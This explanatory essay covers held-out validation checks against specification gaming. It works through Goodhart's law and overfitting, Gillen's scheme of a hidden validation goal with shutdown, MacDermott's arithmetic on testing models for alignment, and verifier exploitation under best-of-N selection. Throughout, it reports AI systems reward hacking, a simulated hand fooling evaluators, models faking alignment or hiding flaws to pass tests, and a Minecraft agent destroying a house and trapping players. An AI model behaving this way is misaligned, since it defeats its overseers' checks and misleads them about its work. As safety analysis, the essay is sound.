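# Validation sets as a defence against specification gaming: what they can and cannot rule out

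## Specification gaming, overfitting and held-out sets

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies a goal as written but defeats its purpose. It occurs wherever people train a computer system to increase a score, because the score is only a proxy for what they want. In one proposed defence, the designers hold back some of what they know about the result they want, let the system work on the rest, and then check the output against what they held back. Machine-learning practitioners routinely use this method against overfitting, in which a model matches its training data too closely and then predicts badly on new data. Whether it also works against specification gaming depends on how much the two faults have in common.

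In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. The arm learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. *Specification gaming*, a DeepMind article by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), describes how the arm gamed one version of the reward. The designers wanted a red brick on top of a blue one, and they rewarded the height of the red brick's bottom face when the arm was not touching it. Turning the brick upside down also raises its bottom face and is much easier than lifting it, lining it up and letting go, so the trained arm flipped the brick over and left it on the table.

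When the stated goal is a training reward or a test score, as here, researchers often call the behaviour reward hacking. Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples of specification gaming by April 2020. They blame the stated task and not the learning algorithm, which found a way to get reward, as it was designed to do. The same ability to find unexpected solutions led AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, to play Move 37, which surprised human experts and proved pivotal in the game. Krakovna and colleagues place the flipped brick and Move 37 on one spectrum and say that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds of surprise apart. Distinguishing them requires further information about what the designers wanted. They also expect specification gaming to become a bigger problem as optimisation pressure increases, meaning how hard a search pushes the score up, because a strong algorithm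 can find an intricate loophole that a weak one would miss.

Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, distinguish the ideal specification, which is what the designer wants, from the design specification, which is the proxy the designer builds into the system, and the revealed specification, which is what the system then does. Anyone watching the video of the Lego arm can see the mismatch, but Rudner and Toner worry more about mismatches that do not show up in testing. Amazon, for instance, trained a tool on the CVs of people it had already hired, and its engineers found only after several months that the tool gave lower ratings to CVs with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Nobody could have seen that fault by looking at how well the tool matched past hiring, so a useful check would have needed something that the training had left out.

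### Extreme solutions and Goodhart's law

The trouble with the brick is a case of a more general problem called edge instantiation, in which an optimiser finds an extreme solution that its designers did not foresee. The wiki entry *Edge instantiation*, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky last edited in March 2016, gives a reason to expect such extremes. It credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the observation that maximising some features of a solution tends to drive the unconstrained features to extreme values. For example, an optimiser told to produce as many smiling faces as possible would shrink each face to molecular size, because nobody specified how large a face should be.

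The entry also describes a thought experiment about patching. A machine is told to fill a cauldron and floods the building, because its goal counted more water as better. Its designers forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, so it builds helper machines within that limit, and the helpers flood the building. Suppose instead that the goal gives full marks for four buckets and no extra marks for more. Refilling the cauldron repeatedly might raise the chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%, so a machine that maximises its expected score would still flood the building.

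These are thought experiments about machines far more capable than the Lego arm, and the entry presents the problem as a hypothesis. But they give a reason to doubt that designers can repair a goal one loophole at a time, since ruling out one extreme outcome still leaves the next one possible. A check that caught bad results nobody had foreseen would be more useful than a fix for one more loophole.

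In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart described a related problem in monetary policy, writing that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its popular form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimising a proxy can break its link with the goal.

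In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so choosing the highest score also selects for positive noise. In the extremal variant, optimisation pushes the system into conditions where the proxy no longer tracks the goal in the same way, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. In the causal variant, someone's intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal. For example, a teacher who alters grades raises them without anyone learning more. In the adversarial variant, another agent with different aims exploits the proxy, as in the possibly legendary story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

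The variants differ in how much harm they do. In the regressional variant, suppose that goal and noise are independent and normally distributed around zero with equal variance. Then on average half of any high score is noise, so a candidate that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2. It is still a better bet than a candidate that scores 1. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this shortfall as unavoidable with any inexact measure. The flipped brick is a worse failure, because the height of the bottom face indicates stacking only while the brick is upright. Once the arm has turned it over, a high score is no evidence of stacking.

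### Overfitting and the three data sets

A little arithmetic shows what overfitting is. Suppose a seedling starts from nothing and grows exactly 2 centimetres a week, and a gardener measures it with a ruler that errs by 1 centimetre, sometimes up and sometimes down. In weeks 0 to 4 the readings are 1, 1, 5, 5 and 9. These five readings are the training set, the data to which the gardener fits a model. The best straight line through them is

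height = 0.2 + 2 × week,

and it misses the readings by about 1 centimetre on average. A polynomial with five adjustable coefficients can do better, since it can pass through all five points exactly. Judged by the training set, the polynomial wins.

Its advantage comes entirely from matching the ruler's errors. Halfway through the first week, it puts the plant's height at minus 0.6 centimetres. For week 5 it predicts 41 centimetres, while the line predicts 10.2 and the actual height is 10.

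The week 5 reading can expose the fault if the gardener has kept it out of the fitting. If the reading is 9 centimetres, the line misses it by 1.2 centimetres and the polynomial by 32, so the gardener keeps the line. A reading used this way belongs to a validation set, which is a held-out set whose results people use to decide what to keep, change or reject.

A test set is a held-out set that the gardener uses once, at the end, after all the choices are over. Say the reading for week 6 is 13. The line predicts 12.2, which is a fair sign of how well it forecasts. With only two candidates this last step may look fussy. But suppose the gardener had tried a thousand curves and kept whichever came closest to the reading for week 5. The winner might have got there by luck, and its score for week 5 would then flatter it, whereas week 6 had no part in the choice. (Some authors swap the names "validation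 set" and "test set", which causes endless confusion.)

The example is harsher than most because weeks 5 and 6 lie beyond the range of the fitted data. Practitioners more often draw all three sets from the same pool of examples, and overfitting then usually does less damage. The shared pool also makes the check very informative, but this dependence on a shared pool causes difficulty when the thing to check is a goal.

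### Gaming a goal as a kind of overfitting

The polynomial fitted the readings perfectly but described the plant badly, much as the Lego arm scored well on the reward but stacked badly. Each optimiser found an odd solution that met all the criteria its designers had given it. The week 5 reading, which was not used in the fit, would have exposed the polynomial's failure. The arm's failure could have been exposed by checking that the red brick's top face was above its bottom face, one of the conditions that Krakovna and colleagues list as missing from the reward.

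*Too much efficiency makes everything worse* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2022) explicitly connects overfitting to Goodhart's law and proposes applying the remedies for overfitting to Goodhart problems of every sort, in schools, markets and governments as well as in software. In its opening example, a researcher who wants an accurate image classifier cannot train it on the test images, so he trains it on other images. He also replaces accuracy with a related quantity that is easier to optimise. At first the proxy and the goal improve together. Later the goal stops improving, and with enough further optimisation it often gets worse while the proxy still improves. Sohl-Dickstein calls this last stage the strong version of Goodhart's law.

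Of Sohl-Dickstein's remedies, only early stopping depends on a held-out set. The researcher watches the error on the validation set during training and stops when it begins to rise, even if the error on the training set is still falling. Sohl-Dickstein considers this the most effective single tool against catastrophic overfitting. His applications of it to public life are looser, and he admits that some of his wider examples may be facile. Suspending trading when market volatility passes a threshold does involve a second measurement, but leaving less time between a call for proposals and the deadline limits how hard people can optimise, without measuring anything. He leaves open what would serve as the validation set for a goal.

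In machine learning, a much larger model often overfits less, but this remedy also transfers poorly to specification gaming. Sohl-Dickstein fitted models to ten data points and found that one with ten parameters behaved wildly away from those points, as the gardener's polynomial does with five coefficients and five readings, while one with 10,000 parameters ran smoothly through all ten. When the goal is badly stated, more power seems likely to make matters worse because, as Krakovna and colleagues explain, a stronger algorithm finds the loophole. Sohl-Dickstein thinks it is a terrible idea to make institutions blindly better at pursuing the wrong goals.

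A more basic difficulty with the analogy, for held-out sets, is that a goal, unlike a data set, usually does not consist of many similar items. Two hundred test photographs from the same source as the training photographs are two hundred small trials of the same question. If a classifier labels 90% of them correctly, its accuracy on further photographs of that kind can be estimated with a margin of error of about four percentage points. A goal such as having a hot cup of coffee on the desk in five minutes has no comparable set of items to sample. The online post *Detect Goodhart and shut down* proposes to get round this by describing the goal in more ways than necessary, so that designers can hold some descriptions back. But such descriptions do not come from a common pool. A limit on noise in the house and a limit on electricity use test different things, so a plan's success on both cannot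 be used to estimate, with a margin of error, whether it will meet a third requirement that nobody wrote down.

The ruler's errors in weeks 0 to 4 contained no information about its error in week 5, and nothing had steered the polynomial towards the later reading. An optimiser, however, may be able to steer towards passing the check. Goodhart's law seems to be broader than overfitting because its standard examples include adversaries who are trying to break the proxy, as one commenter argued under another online post, *Tests make creating AI hard*, in reply to a commenter who had equated the two. In the regressional variant of the law, a second measurement with independent errors gives a fair estimate of how much the first one exaggerated. With an adversary, this holds only while the adversary cannot also aim at the second measurement, and a planner that knows about the check may try to get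 past it.

A system can learn to game a check without knowing that the check exists. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that was supposed to learn to grasp an object, with human evaluators judging its attempts through a camera. The hand ended up hovering between the camera and the object, where it looked to the evaluators as if it had a grip. The judgements were the training signal, so training reinforced whatever earned good ones. If the designers had trained the hand on some other reward and used the evaluators only once, at the end, nothing would have pushed it towards that position.

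## Splitting a goal into a part to optimise and a part to check

In January 2025 Jeremy Gillen, an independent AI safety researcher, published *Detect Goodhart and shut down* on the forum LessWrong. He asked what could serve as a validation set for a goal. He considered machines that choose a plan by predicting its consequences, so people can check the plan before the machine carries it out. He had found no earlier account of his scheme, and he posted it because he thought it probably had fatal flaws and hoped readers would point them out.

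Machine-learning practitioners can hold data back because they usually have more examples than they need. The error they minimise is also easy to split, since it is a sum with one term for each example. A goal usually isn't already divided into parts, so Gillen asks designers to over-specify it first, describing it in more ways than should be necessary to pick out the outcome they want.

### Nine descriptions of a strawberry

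Gillen's main example is a machine that must copy a strawberry exactly at the level of cells, but not of molecules. Its designers describe the finished copy, the kind of plan they expect to produce it, and the later consequences of success. They also describe the strawberry at several levels of abstraction, for example with a photograph and a chemical map. The table lists the nine descriptions in *Detect Goodhart and shut down* and shows how Gillen divides them.

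| Kind | Description | Used for |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | How the copy looks to a normal camera from various angles | Target |
| Outcome | The approximate chemical make-up of every 0.01 cubic millimetres | Target |
| Outcome | The number, types and positions of the cells | Validation |
| Outcome | No difference between the world outside the room and the same world if the machine had done nothing | Target |
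| Plan | The effort involved, such as energy, thinking time or materials | Target |
| Plan | No nano-scale machines that can copy themselves | Validation |
| Plan | How normal the plan is, according to a statistical model of normal plans | Target |
| Consequences | Laboratory comparisons of the two strawberries, with expected differences under an electron microscope and expected similarities in a chemical analysis | Target |
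| Consequences | No effect on quantities outside the room, such as world population, or biomass within 100 kilometres after 50 and 5,000 days | Validation |

The six descriptions marked "target" form the target goal, which the designers give to the optimiser. The other three form the validation goal, which the designers hold back to check the optimiser's plan. Gillen holds back one description of each kind, so the check covers the fruit, the method and the aftermath.

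All nine descriptions must be in a form that the machine's internal world model can evaluate. Gillen admits that nobody quite knows how to translate them into that form, and he sets the problem aside.

### Running the check

Gillen writes *g* for the target goal, *q* for the validation goal, *O* for the optimiser and *WM* for the world model. *WM*(*p*, *g*) is true if the model predicts that plan *p* will achieve *g*. The optimiser produces a plan from the target goal alone,

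*p* = *O*(*WM*, *g*),

and the check is whether *WM*(*p*, *q*) is true. The optimiser never receives *q*. But the same world model makes the predictions at both steps, so a factual mistake in the model can spoil both of them. If the model wrongly treats some solvent as harmless, the optimiser may use it and the check may approve it. The check can expose a badly written goal, but it is much less use against a false belief about the world.

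Gillen gives no sample plans, but suppose the optimiser proposes to print a strawberry-shaped lump of gel, with each chemical in roughly the right place. The gel only has to match the average composition of each 0.01 cubic millimetre cube, which is about a fifth of a millimetre across and has room for many plant cells. The lump looks right in photographs and takes little energy to make. Printing gel is also fairly normal and doesn't affect the world outside the room. The lump might even pass the laboratory comparisons if the designers wrote them loosely because they expected the copy to look different under an electron microscope.

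The gel could satisfy all six parts of the target goal, but it fails the check because a real strawberry has millions of cells and the gel has none.

A sound plan might grow living cells from the original strawberry and print them in the same positions. The result would look right and have the right chemistry, with the right cells in the right places. It should also have no effect on the surrounding biomass after 5,000 days. However, plant cells copy themselves, so a carelessly worded ban on tiny self-copying machines might cover them, and the check would then reject a good result. Gillen acknowledges that the designers must write both parts of the goal very carefully by hand.

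If a plan passes, Gillen counts this as good news, since nothing had optimised the plan to pass. If it fails, he concludes that the target goal is unsafe and that the designers must rework it. Discarding the plan is not enough, because the gel
 met all six conditions that they took to describe a strawberry, and the next plan from the same conditions could exploit the same gap. They also cannot keep rewording the goal until some plan passes, which Gillen says would amount to training on the validation set. The scheme assumes that the planner does not know about the check, and the second half of his post proposes a version for planners that do.

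A plan can also fail because the model is incompetent. One commenter reported that Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic language model, took apart someone's house in Minecraft after being asked to collect wood. A held-out check that existing houses were still standing would have flagged this. Gillen suspected the model had not seen or understood enough of its surroundings, in which case a better goal would not have helped much. The commenter thought both the model's competence and its goal were at fault, since an instruction to spare the house might have prevented the damage.

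The same commenter's other example looks more like gaming. When players asked Claude to protect them, it teleported to them and built walls around them whenever monsters were near. This kept the players safe but left them unable to move. Both examples are anecdotes from a comment thread, and neither had a held-out check, but they show that designers would have to find the cause of a failure before rewriting anything.

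### What the two parts must contain

The target goal has to be sufficient, as far as its designers can tell, to specify the outcome they want. Gillen expects his six descriptions to be sufficient for the strawberry, though he is not confident that a powerful optimiser would find no exploit. If the designers had specified only what the fruit should look like, a wax model would fail the check, but they would learn nothing from the failure because they already knew they had asked for too little. A failure is informative when the designers believed that any plan meeting the target goal would also meet the validation goal, because a single counterexample disproves that belief.

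The validation goal does not have to pick out the outcome by itself. Gillen's second example is a machine that brings someone coffee, and its target goal is one sentence, that the user has hot coffee on the desk in five minutes. The validation goal has nine conditions:

- The building's use of energy, water and gas stays within normal bounds.
- There are no loud noises in the house in the next five minutes.
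- The number of people in the house stays the same.
- The plan does not change how many people will probably visit over the next week.
- Electromagnetic radiation stays roughly within the same bounds.
- People in the vicinity spend roughly as much money as before.
- No information that someone could act on leaves the building.
- The machine boils the water in the kitchen kettle.
- The machine uses the coffee grounds in the cupboard.

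A machine that did nothing would satisfy the first seven. They don't measure whether the coffee arrived, which is what the target goal is for, but they can detect a plan that delivers it in a terrible way.

The coffee example fits the scheme less well than the strawberry example. Nothing in the sentence about hot coffee limits noise or expense, so the designers should not be very surprised if edge instantiation produced a noisy and expensive plan. They would learn that their sentence was too short, which they could have worked out beforehand. A failure would be much more instructive if the target goal included a few limits on side effects and the validation goal included some others.

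### The dispute over unexpected solutions

The validation goal should also contain only things that the designers actually want. This condition came out of an exchange in the comments with Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher. Byrnes objected that people will want advanced AI systems to find clever, unexpected solutions, but that these have the same structure as gaming and people distinguish the two only by whether they like the result. On this view, any system that reliably blocks gaming will also block good surprises. Byrnes called this an alignment tax, meaning usefulness that developers give up for safety, and allowed that it might be worth accepting.

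Krakovna and colleagues had met the same difficulty when they could find no objective way to separate the flipped Lego brick from AlphaGo's Move 37. Gillen replied that there is a principled distinction, because only a gamed plan exploits a difference between the goal as written and the goal people actually have. Anyone with more information about the actual goal can therefore look for that difference. The validation goal supplies such information, and as long as it contains only things people want, a clever plan should pass however odd its method.

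Byrnes and Gillen disagree less than they seem to. Byrnes is right that measuring how odd a plan is can't show whether it is gaming, since printing a strawberry from gel and printing one from living cells are both odd plans. Gillen's distinction depends on comparing the plan with what people want from a strawberry, and it works only to the extent that the designers have written that down.

Byrnes sees no problem left to solve if people have a complete and correct description of what they want, or if they can read and understand the plan before the machine acts. Otherwise, he thinks it matters why they wrote each condition. If a designer adds a condition only because she expects a solution to look that way, she rules out solutions she did not expect. Adding conditions that seem redundant to her does no harm and is good conservative design. Byrnes thought it better still to hold back some of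 the redundant conditions and shut the machine down if its plan violates them. On rereading the post, he judged that it mostly recommended this, but that some of its conditions were mere expectations.

Gillen agreed that he had perhaps included too many expectations. But he pointed out that people often want what they expect. He expects a machine to make coffee quietly, and he also wants it to. If its first plan is noisy, something has gone badly wrong with the goal.

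His coffee list contains both sorts of condition. Suppose a colleague has offered to share a flask of fresh, hot coffee in the next room. A machine that pours a cup from it uses neither the kettle nor the grounds in the cupboard, so it fails two conditions, although most users would be delighted. A reasonable way to sort such conditions is to ask whether the user would mind a violation if they found out about it later. Few people would mind that the machine hadn't used the kettle, but most would mind if it had sent private information out of the building.

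The ban on self-copying machines in the strawberry example is harder to sort. Hardly anyone objects to such machines for their own sake, but people fear them because they cannot predict what the machines would do. The ban is therefore a precaution, and it might rule out a harmless and ingenious plan. The designers may decide to accept Byrnes's tax here. They also accept it in the target goal, where Gillen put the requirement that the plan be fairly normal. An optimiser that has to stay close to normal plans will probably never propose anything like Move 37, so the designers will get no alarm alerting them to what they missed.

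An example with invented numbers shows how mere expectations about method weaken the check. Suppose designers write 1,000 target goals, 900 sound and 100 flawed, and the check rejects 1% of the plans from sound goals and 60% of the plans from flawed ones. It raises 69 alarms, 60 of them real. If the designers then add a condition about method that rejects 30% of the plans that used to pass, whether good or bad, the check raises about 348 alarms, of which only 72 are real. It catches 12 more flawed goals but also raises about 267 more false alarms. With nearly four false alarms for every real one, people may well stop taking the alarms seriously.

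### Shuttle software and the response to failure

Byrnes approved of the scheme on the condition that a shutdown provokes a response from the institution. He suggested dismissing whoever was in charge of the target goal and starting over. He compared the scheme to NASA's checks on the Space Shuttle's software, which the physicist Richard Feynman described in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* for the presidential commission on the 1986 Challenger accident. The Shuttle's computers ran more than 250,000 lines of code and controlled the whole ascent to orbit and much of the descent.

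The programmers checked each new line of code, then whole sections, and finally the complete system. An independent group then took an adversarial attitude to the programmers and tested the software as if it were a customer who had just received it. If this group found an error, everyone treated it as very serious and studied how it had arisen. The group had found such errors only about six times in the software's history.

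Feynman stresses that this verification did not make the software safe, and was "merely a test of that safety". The programmers were supposed to deliver correct code without relying on anyone to catch their mistakes, so each mistake the testers found was also evidence of a fault in the programmers' methods. Likewise, designers using Gillen's scheme should write the target goal as carefully as if there were no check. But six errors in the Shuttle's history give little idea of how often an optimiser's plans would fail, because NASA's programmers were trying to write software that worked, whereas an optimiser looks for anything that satisfies the target goal.

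Elsewhere in the Shuttle programme, people responded to warnings by relaxing the standard. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, although the design allowed for no erosion. On one flight the gas eroded a third of a seal's radius. Engineers had found in an experiment that a seal failed only when cut to a depth of one radius, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman answers that a new bridge has no safety factor if a crack runs a third of the way through a beam, because the design has already failed.

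The turbine blades in the main engines have a similar history. The aviation authorities count a cracked blade as a failure, and NASA at first adopted their rule that two sample engines must each run without failure for twice the time it wanted to certify. When cracks appeared, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds of full-power running, the point at which inspectors had already found a crack. Later it was claimed that only a completely fractured blade should count, and Feynman remarks that "with this definition no engine has yet failed". Engineers also changed the shape of the blades, treated their surface and insulated them against sudden heat, and the new blades had not cracked when he wrote. In the strawberry example, redesigning the blades is like finding out why the target goal let the gel through, and redefining failure is like deciding, once the gel has failed, that a strawberry doesn't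 need cells.

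## Selecting what passes a check and optimising to pass it

Gillen forbids designers to keep rewording a goal until some plan passes the check. Suppose they instead discard the goal after each failure and write a new one without regard to what went wrong. They still stop at the first plan that passes, but they reach it only by luck. In March 2025, the AI safety researcher Matt MacDermott published a numerical example that shows how much this difference can matter. His example is about training whole AI models, and the check tests whether a model is aligned, meaning that it has the goals its developers intended.

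### Retraining until a model passes

The developers in the example have a list of training ideas. An idea drawn at random produces an aligned model 10% of the time. They also have a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. However, slightly changing the weights of any misaligned model that fails the test would produce another misaligned model that passes.

Suppose the developers keep the test out of training and run it only on the finished model. If the model fails, they discard it and draw another idea. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are aligned, and 90 of these pass. Another 90 passes come from the 900 misaligned models, so half of the models that pass are aligned. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

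P(aligned | pass) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.5.

Now suppose they penalise failure during training instead. The 810 misaligned models that would have failed are each a small change away from passing, and the penalty favours that change. Nearly all 1,000 models then pass, but only 100 are aligned, so a model that passes still has a 10% chance of being aligned. MacDermott is less sure of this figure than of the 50%, which follows from the set-up, because nobody can be sure in advance how the penalty will alter training.

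He compares two people who each want to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Alice stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence, and the first person who can do it does speak French. Bob puts up a poster offering the money to the first person who can say the same sentence in French. Anyone who walks past can get the translation from ChatGPT, so Bob's winner is no more likely to speak French than anyone else in the street.

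Alice's method costs more. Only 18% of the models pass, so the developers should expect about 5.6 training runs for each model that passes. At $10 billion a run, a hypothetical price from one response to MacDermott, that comes to $56 billion.

How much a second test helps depends on how far its errors overlap with the first test's. Suppose it is also right 90% of the time on both kinds of model. If its errors are independent of the first test's, 81 aligned models and 9 misaligned ones pass both tests, so a model that passes both has a 90% probability of being aligned. If the two tests err on exactly the same models, the second adds nothing. The table also includes an intermediate case, in which half of the misaligned models that pass one test also pass the other.

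| How the developers use the tests | Passes per 1,000 models | Share of passes aligned | Runs per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test, discarding failures | 180 | 50% | 5.6 |
| One test, training against it | About 1,000 | About 10% | About 1 |
| Two tests with independent errors | 90 | 90% | 11.1 |
| Two tests that share half their false passes | 126 | 64% | 7.9 |
| Two tests with identical errors | 180 | 50% | 5.6 |

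Independent errors are probably hard to achieve, because the same people tend to write both tests and bring the same assumptions to each. In a forum discussion of this difficulty, one participant suggested measuring the overlap by taking several methods of detecting misbehaviour and training a model against one of them. Researchers would then measure how much less the model misbehaves and how much worse the other methods have become at catching the misbehaviour that remains.

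### Low odds and shared failures

MacDermott argues against the view that developers who detect misalignment can only pause AI development, which he considers implausible, or train against the detector, which he considers doomed. They can also throw the model away, though he concedes that this may not get them far. If only 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the probability that a model is aligned to about 2%. Even the test in his main example would raise it from 1% to only about 8%.

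He adds that a few decent detectors could be as good as one very good one if they are independent. It would take seven detectors as weak as the one that raises 1% to 2% to get above 50%, because each one doubles the odds, which start at 1 to 99.

A harder problem, raised by one commenter, is that the calculation treats each training idea as a separate draw, when ideas may well succeed or fail together. Alignment may be easy, so that many of them work, or hard, so that almost none do. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. If the test's errors are independent between runs and the first model passes, the probability that it is aligned is still 50%. If the first model fails and the next one passes, the two results cancel out, leaving the original 10%. After two failures and a pass, the probability is about 1%.

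Developers who keep trying until something passes will eventually get a pass, whether or not any of their ideas work. Before they start, their chance of ending up with an aligned model is therefore 10%, the same as if they had no test. A pass is hard to interpret without knowing how many failures came before it.

MacDermott agreed that his method matters only if some ideas work and others don't. He doubted that every idea would work, even if alignment turned out to be easy, so he thought testing would still help.

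### Tests that belong in training

A longer response to MacDermott disputed the idea that developers are always better off keeping a test out of training. It uses Bayes' rule in the form

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before the test × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned),

and its main point is that the training method affects both the odds before the test and the ratio that multiplies them. In MacDermott's example the odds start at 1 to 9 and the ratio is 9, which gives even odds. Training against the test may bring the ratio down to 1. But if the same training raises the starting odds to even, the developers have lost nothing, and they have saved four or five training runs because nearly every model now passes. If it raises the odds further, they have gained.

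According to the response, training on a test might make models better because a weak model early in training may be unable to fake good behaviour. The pressure to pass then pushes it towards actually behaving well, and the values it forms at that stage may last. A more capable model can learn to fake instead. Training on some tests may do harm. For example, if developers reward models for confessing few mistakes, a mostly aligned model with small flaws loses reward by being honest, while a deceptive one keeps its reward by admitting nothing.

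A company that can afford only one training run cannot discard failures, so it has more reason to use whatever it knows to improve that run. According to the response, a company that can afford several should run good tests on throwaway models to learn which training ideas are bad, and rule those out.

The exchange contains arguments but no experiments, and nobody in it could say how large the effects would be in practice. But the response accepts that a test usually becomes a worse measurement once developers train on it. Even if developers are right to train on one test, they will need another to evaluate the finished model.

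### Good enough or best of many

MacDermott considers developers who stop at the first model that passes. As he acknowledges, practitioners normally use earlier validation scores to decide what to try next, and they aim for the highest score. Even if earlier scores don't influence what they try, choosing the highest-scoring of many models is riskier than accepting the first that is good enough.

Suppose a check scores ordinary candidates accurately from 0 to 10, with all scores equally common. One candidate in 1,000 is worthless but exploits a flaw in the check and scores 100. Someone who accepts the first candidate to score at least 8 will look at about five candidates and end up with a worthless one about 0.5% of the time. That risk is the same however many candidates are waiting. Someone who takes the highest score out of 10 candidates gets a worthless one 1% of the time. With 1,000 candidates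 the figure is 63%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%. (A pass mark is no protection if people set it too high. With a mark of 11, only the worthless candidates pass.)

In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) measured the effects of best-of-N selection, in which a system generates N candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. They set 60 small programming tasks, each with a hidden four-step program. Each step was one of six operations: add 1, subtract 1, double, triple, negate or square. A candidate's true reward was the share of eight inputs on which its output matched the hidden program's.

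They compared two verifiers, meaning programs that score candidates. The sound verifier ran each candidate and scored it by its true reward. The learned verifier was a simple regression model, which they fitted to 1,000 random programs for each task. Its only inputs were a program's length and how often each operation, or pair of neighbouring operations, occurred.

Randomly chosen candidates had an average true reward of 0.079. When the learned verifier selected candidates, their verifier scores kept rising with N, but their true reward peaked near N = 512 and fell to 0.104 at N = 2,048. With the sound verifier, true reward rose throughout, reaching 0.831.

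The design makes this contrast look more impressive than it is. The sound verifier's score was the true reward, so its curve could hardly fall and is best read as an upper limit. The learned verifier was deliberately crude. Reddy M and Karmakar write that optimisation pressure "inverts" such a verifier, but 0.104 is still slightly better than choosing at random.

The fall also did not appear in their own larger replication, whose criteria they fixed in advance. It had 120 tasks, ten operations and about 10 billion possible programs, compared with about 46,000 programs in the small experiment. The true reward levelled off under a crude verifier, at 0.191 for N = 256 and 0.184 for N = 4,096, a difference that could easily be chance. Under a stronger learned verifier, which used 359 features of each program, the true reward kept rising and reached 0.357. But it fell further behind the best available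 reward as N grew. The stronger verifier's choices earned 94% of the best available reward at the start but only 59% at N = 4,096, where the crude verifier's choices earned 32%.

Reddy M and Karmakar then had language models judge real Python code by reading it, without running it. The true measure was whether the code passed its tests. The weaker judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, earned 84% of the best available reward when it chose between 2 candidates and 73% when it chose among 32. The stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell only from 86% to 82%, which may be noise. These figures come from 60 problems, and choosing among 32 candidates is mild selection pressure. Still, the model that wrote the candidates had no instructions to deceive, so selection alone was enough to favour code that the weaker judge overrated.

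Training can optimise against a check much more strongly than choosing from a list can. In one run, Reddy M and Karmakar trained a small language model to write Python for 400 steps, using scores from a fixed learned grader as the reward. The grader's scores rose from 0.44 to 0.62. The true reward peaked at 0.62 and then fell to 0.06, as the model settled on degenerate answers about 17 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). In a matching run, they refitted the grader every 25 steps, using real test results for a tenth of the programs, and the true reward ended at 0.40.

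With only one run of each kind, the refitted grader is limited evidence that good information sometimes belongs in training. But once a grader has learned from a program's test result, that result is no longer an independent check on the grader.

### Why the highest scores can be the worst guide

Why did the reward fall in one experiment and level off in another? Rare, large errors in the check may be part of the answer. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied a simple model in which

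measure = goal + error,

and the error is independent of the goal. Besides the strong version of Goodhart's law, they describe a weak one, in which pushing the measure further is useless but does no harm.

If the goal and the error are both normally distributed, strict selection causes only the regressional shortfall that Manheim and Garrabrant describe. Reddy M and Karmakar prove that in this case the winner's expected true value equals its expected score multiplied by the correlation between measure and goal, with value and score both in standard units. The highest of 10 scores averages about 1.5, the highest of 100 about 2.5 and the highest of 1,000 about 3.2. If the correlation is 0.5, the winner's expected true value is half its expected score in each case.

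The outcome is different when errors are thick-tailed, meaning that very large errors are uncommon but much less rare than under a normal distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider a goal that varies between 0 and 1 and an error that follows a power law, a standard thick-tailed distribution. As selection gets stricter, the expected value of the goal first rises and then falls sharply, until it is no better than for a candidate picked at random.

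Suppose the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect candidate, whose goal value is 1, needs an error above 3 to score above 4. A worthless candidate, whose goal value is 0, needs an error above 4, which is about 43 times less likely. A score above 4 is therefore strong evidence of quality.

Now suppose the errors follow a power law in which errors above 20 are 16 times rarer than errors above 10. The perfect candidate scores above 10 if its error is above 9, and the worthless one if its error is above 10, so the perfect candidate is only about 1.5 times as likely to do so. For a score above 100, it is only 1.04 times as likely.

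Among the candidates that clear such a bar, the better ones tend to score lower. With this power law, errors above some large value are on average a third bigger than that value. A perfect candidate needs an error above 9 to score above 10, so those that do have an average error of 12 and an average score of 13. A worthless candidate needs an error above 10, so its average error and average score are both about 13.3. With a thick tail, candidates that need a larger error to clear the bar overshoot it by more on average.

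As a rough guide for thick-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest selecting no less than a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the candidates, where ρ is the correlation. With a correlation of 0.9, that means keeping about half of them. With 0.99 it means keeping the top 14%, and selecting only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors are normal, their formula for a correlation of 0.99 allows selection down to about one candidate in 50 billion. How hard one can safely select therefore depends on the tail of the error distribution, which a high correlation among ordinary candidates does not reveal. A small sample will contain few of the errors that matter.

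El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose designers had underestimated how addictive its content was. The designers' measure correlated at 0.8 with the true goal across 100,000 versions of the algorithm. The version that scored highest on this measure had a true value of 986, while the best version had a true value of 56,539.

The proofs for power-law errors assume that the error is independent of the goal. Gaming often breaks that assumption, as with the Lego arm, where the reward was most misleading when the brick was upside down. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if the worst outcomes have the errors with the thickest tails, strict selection can push the expected value of the goal down without limit. With a pass-or-fail check, a huge error counts for no more than one just large enough to pass. This offers some protection, but only if the pass mark is moderate.

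### Keeping the reasoning away from the graders

Some language models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor, usually another model, can read it and flag signs of misbehaviour. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), the chain of thought may reveal things that training explicitly rewards the model for not showing in its outputs, such as an intention to misbehave.

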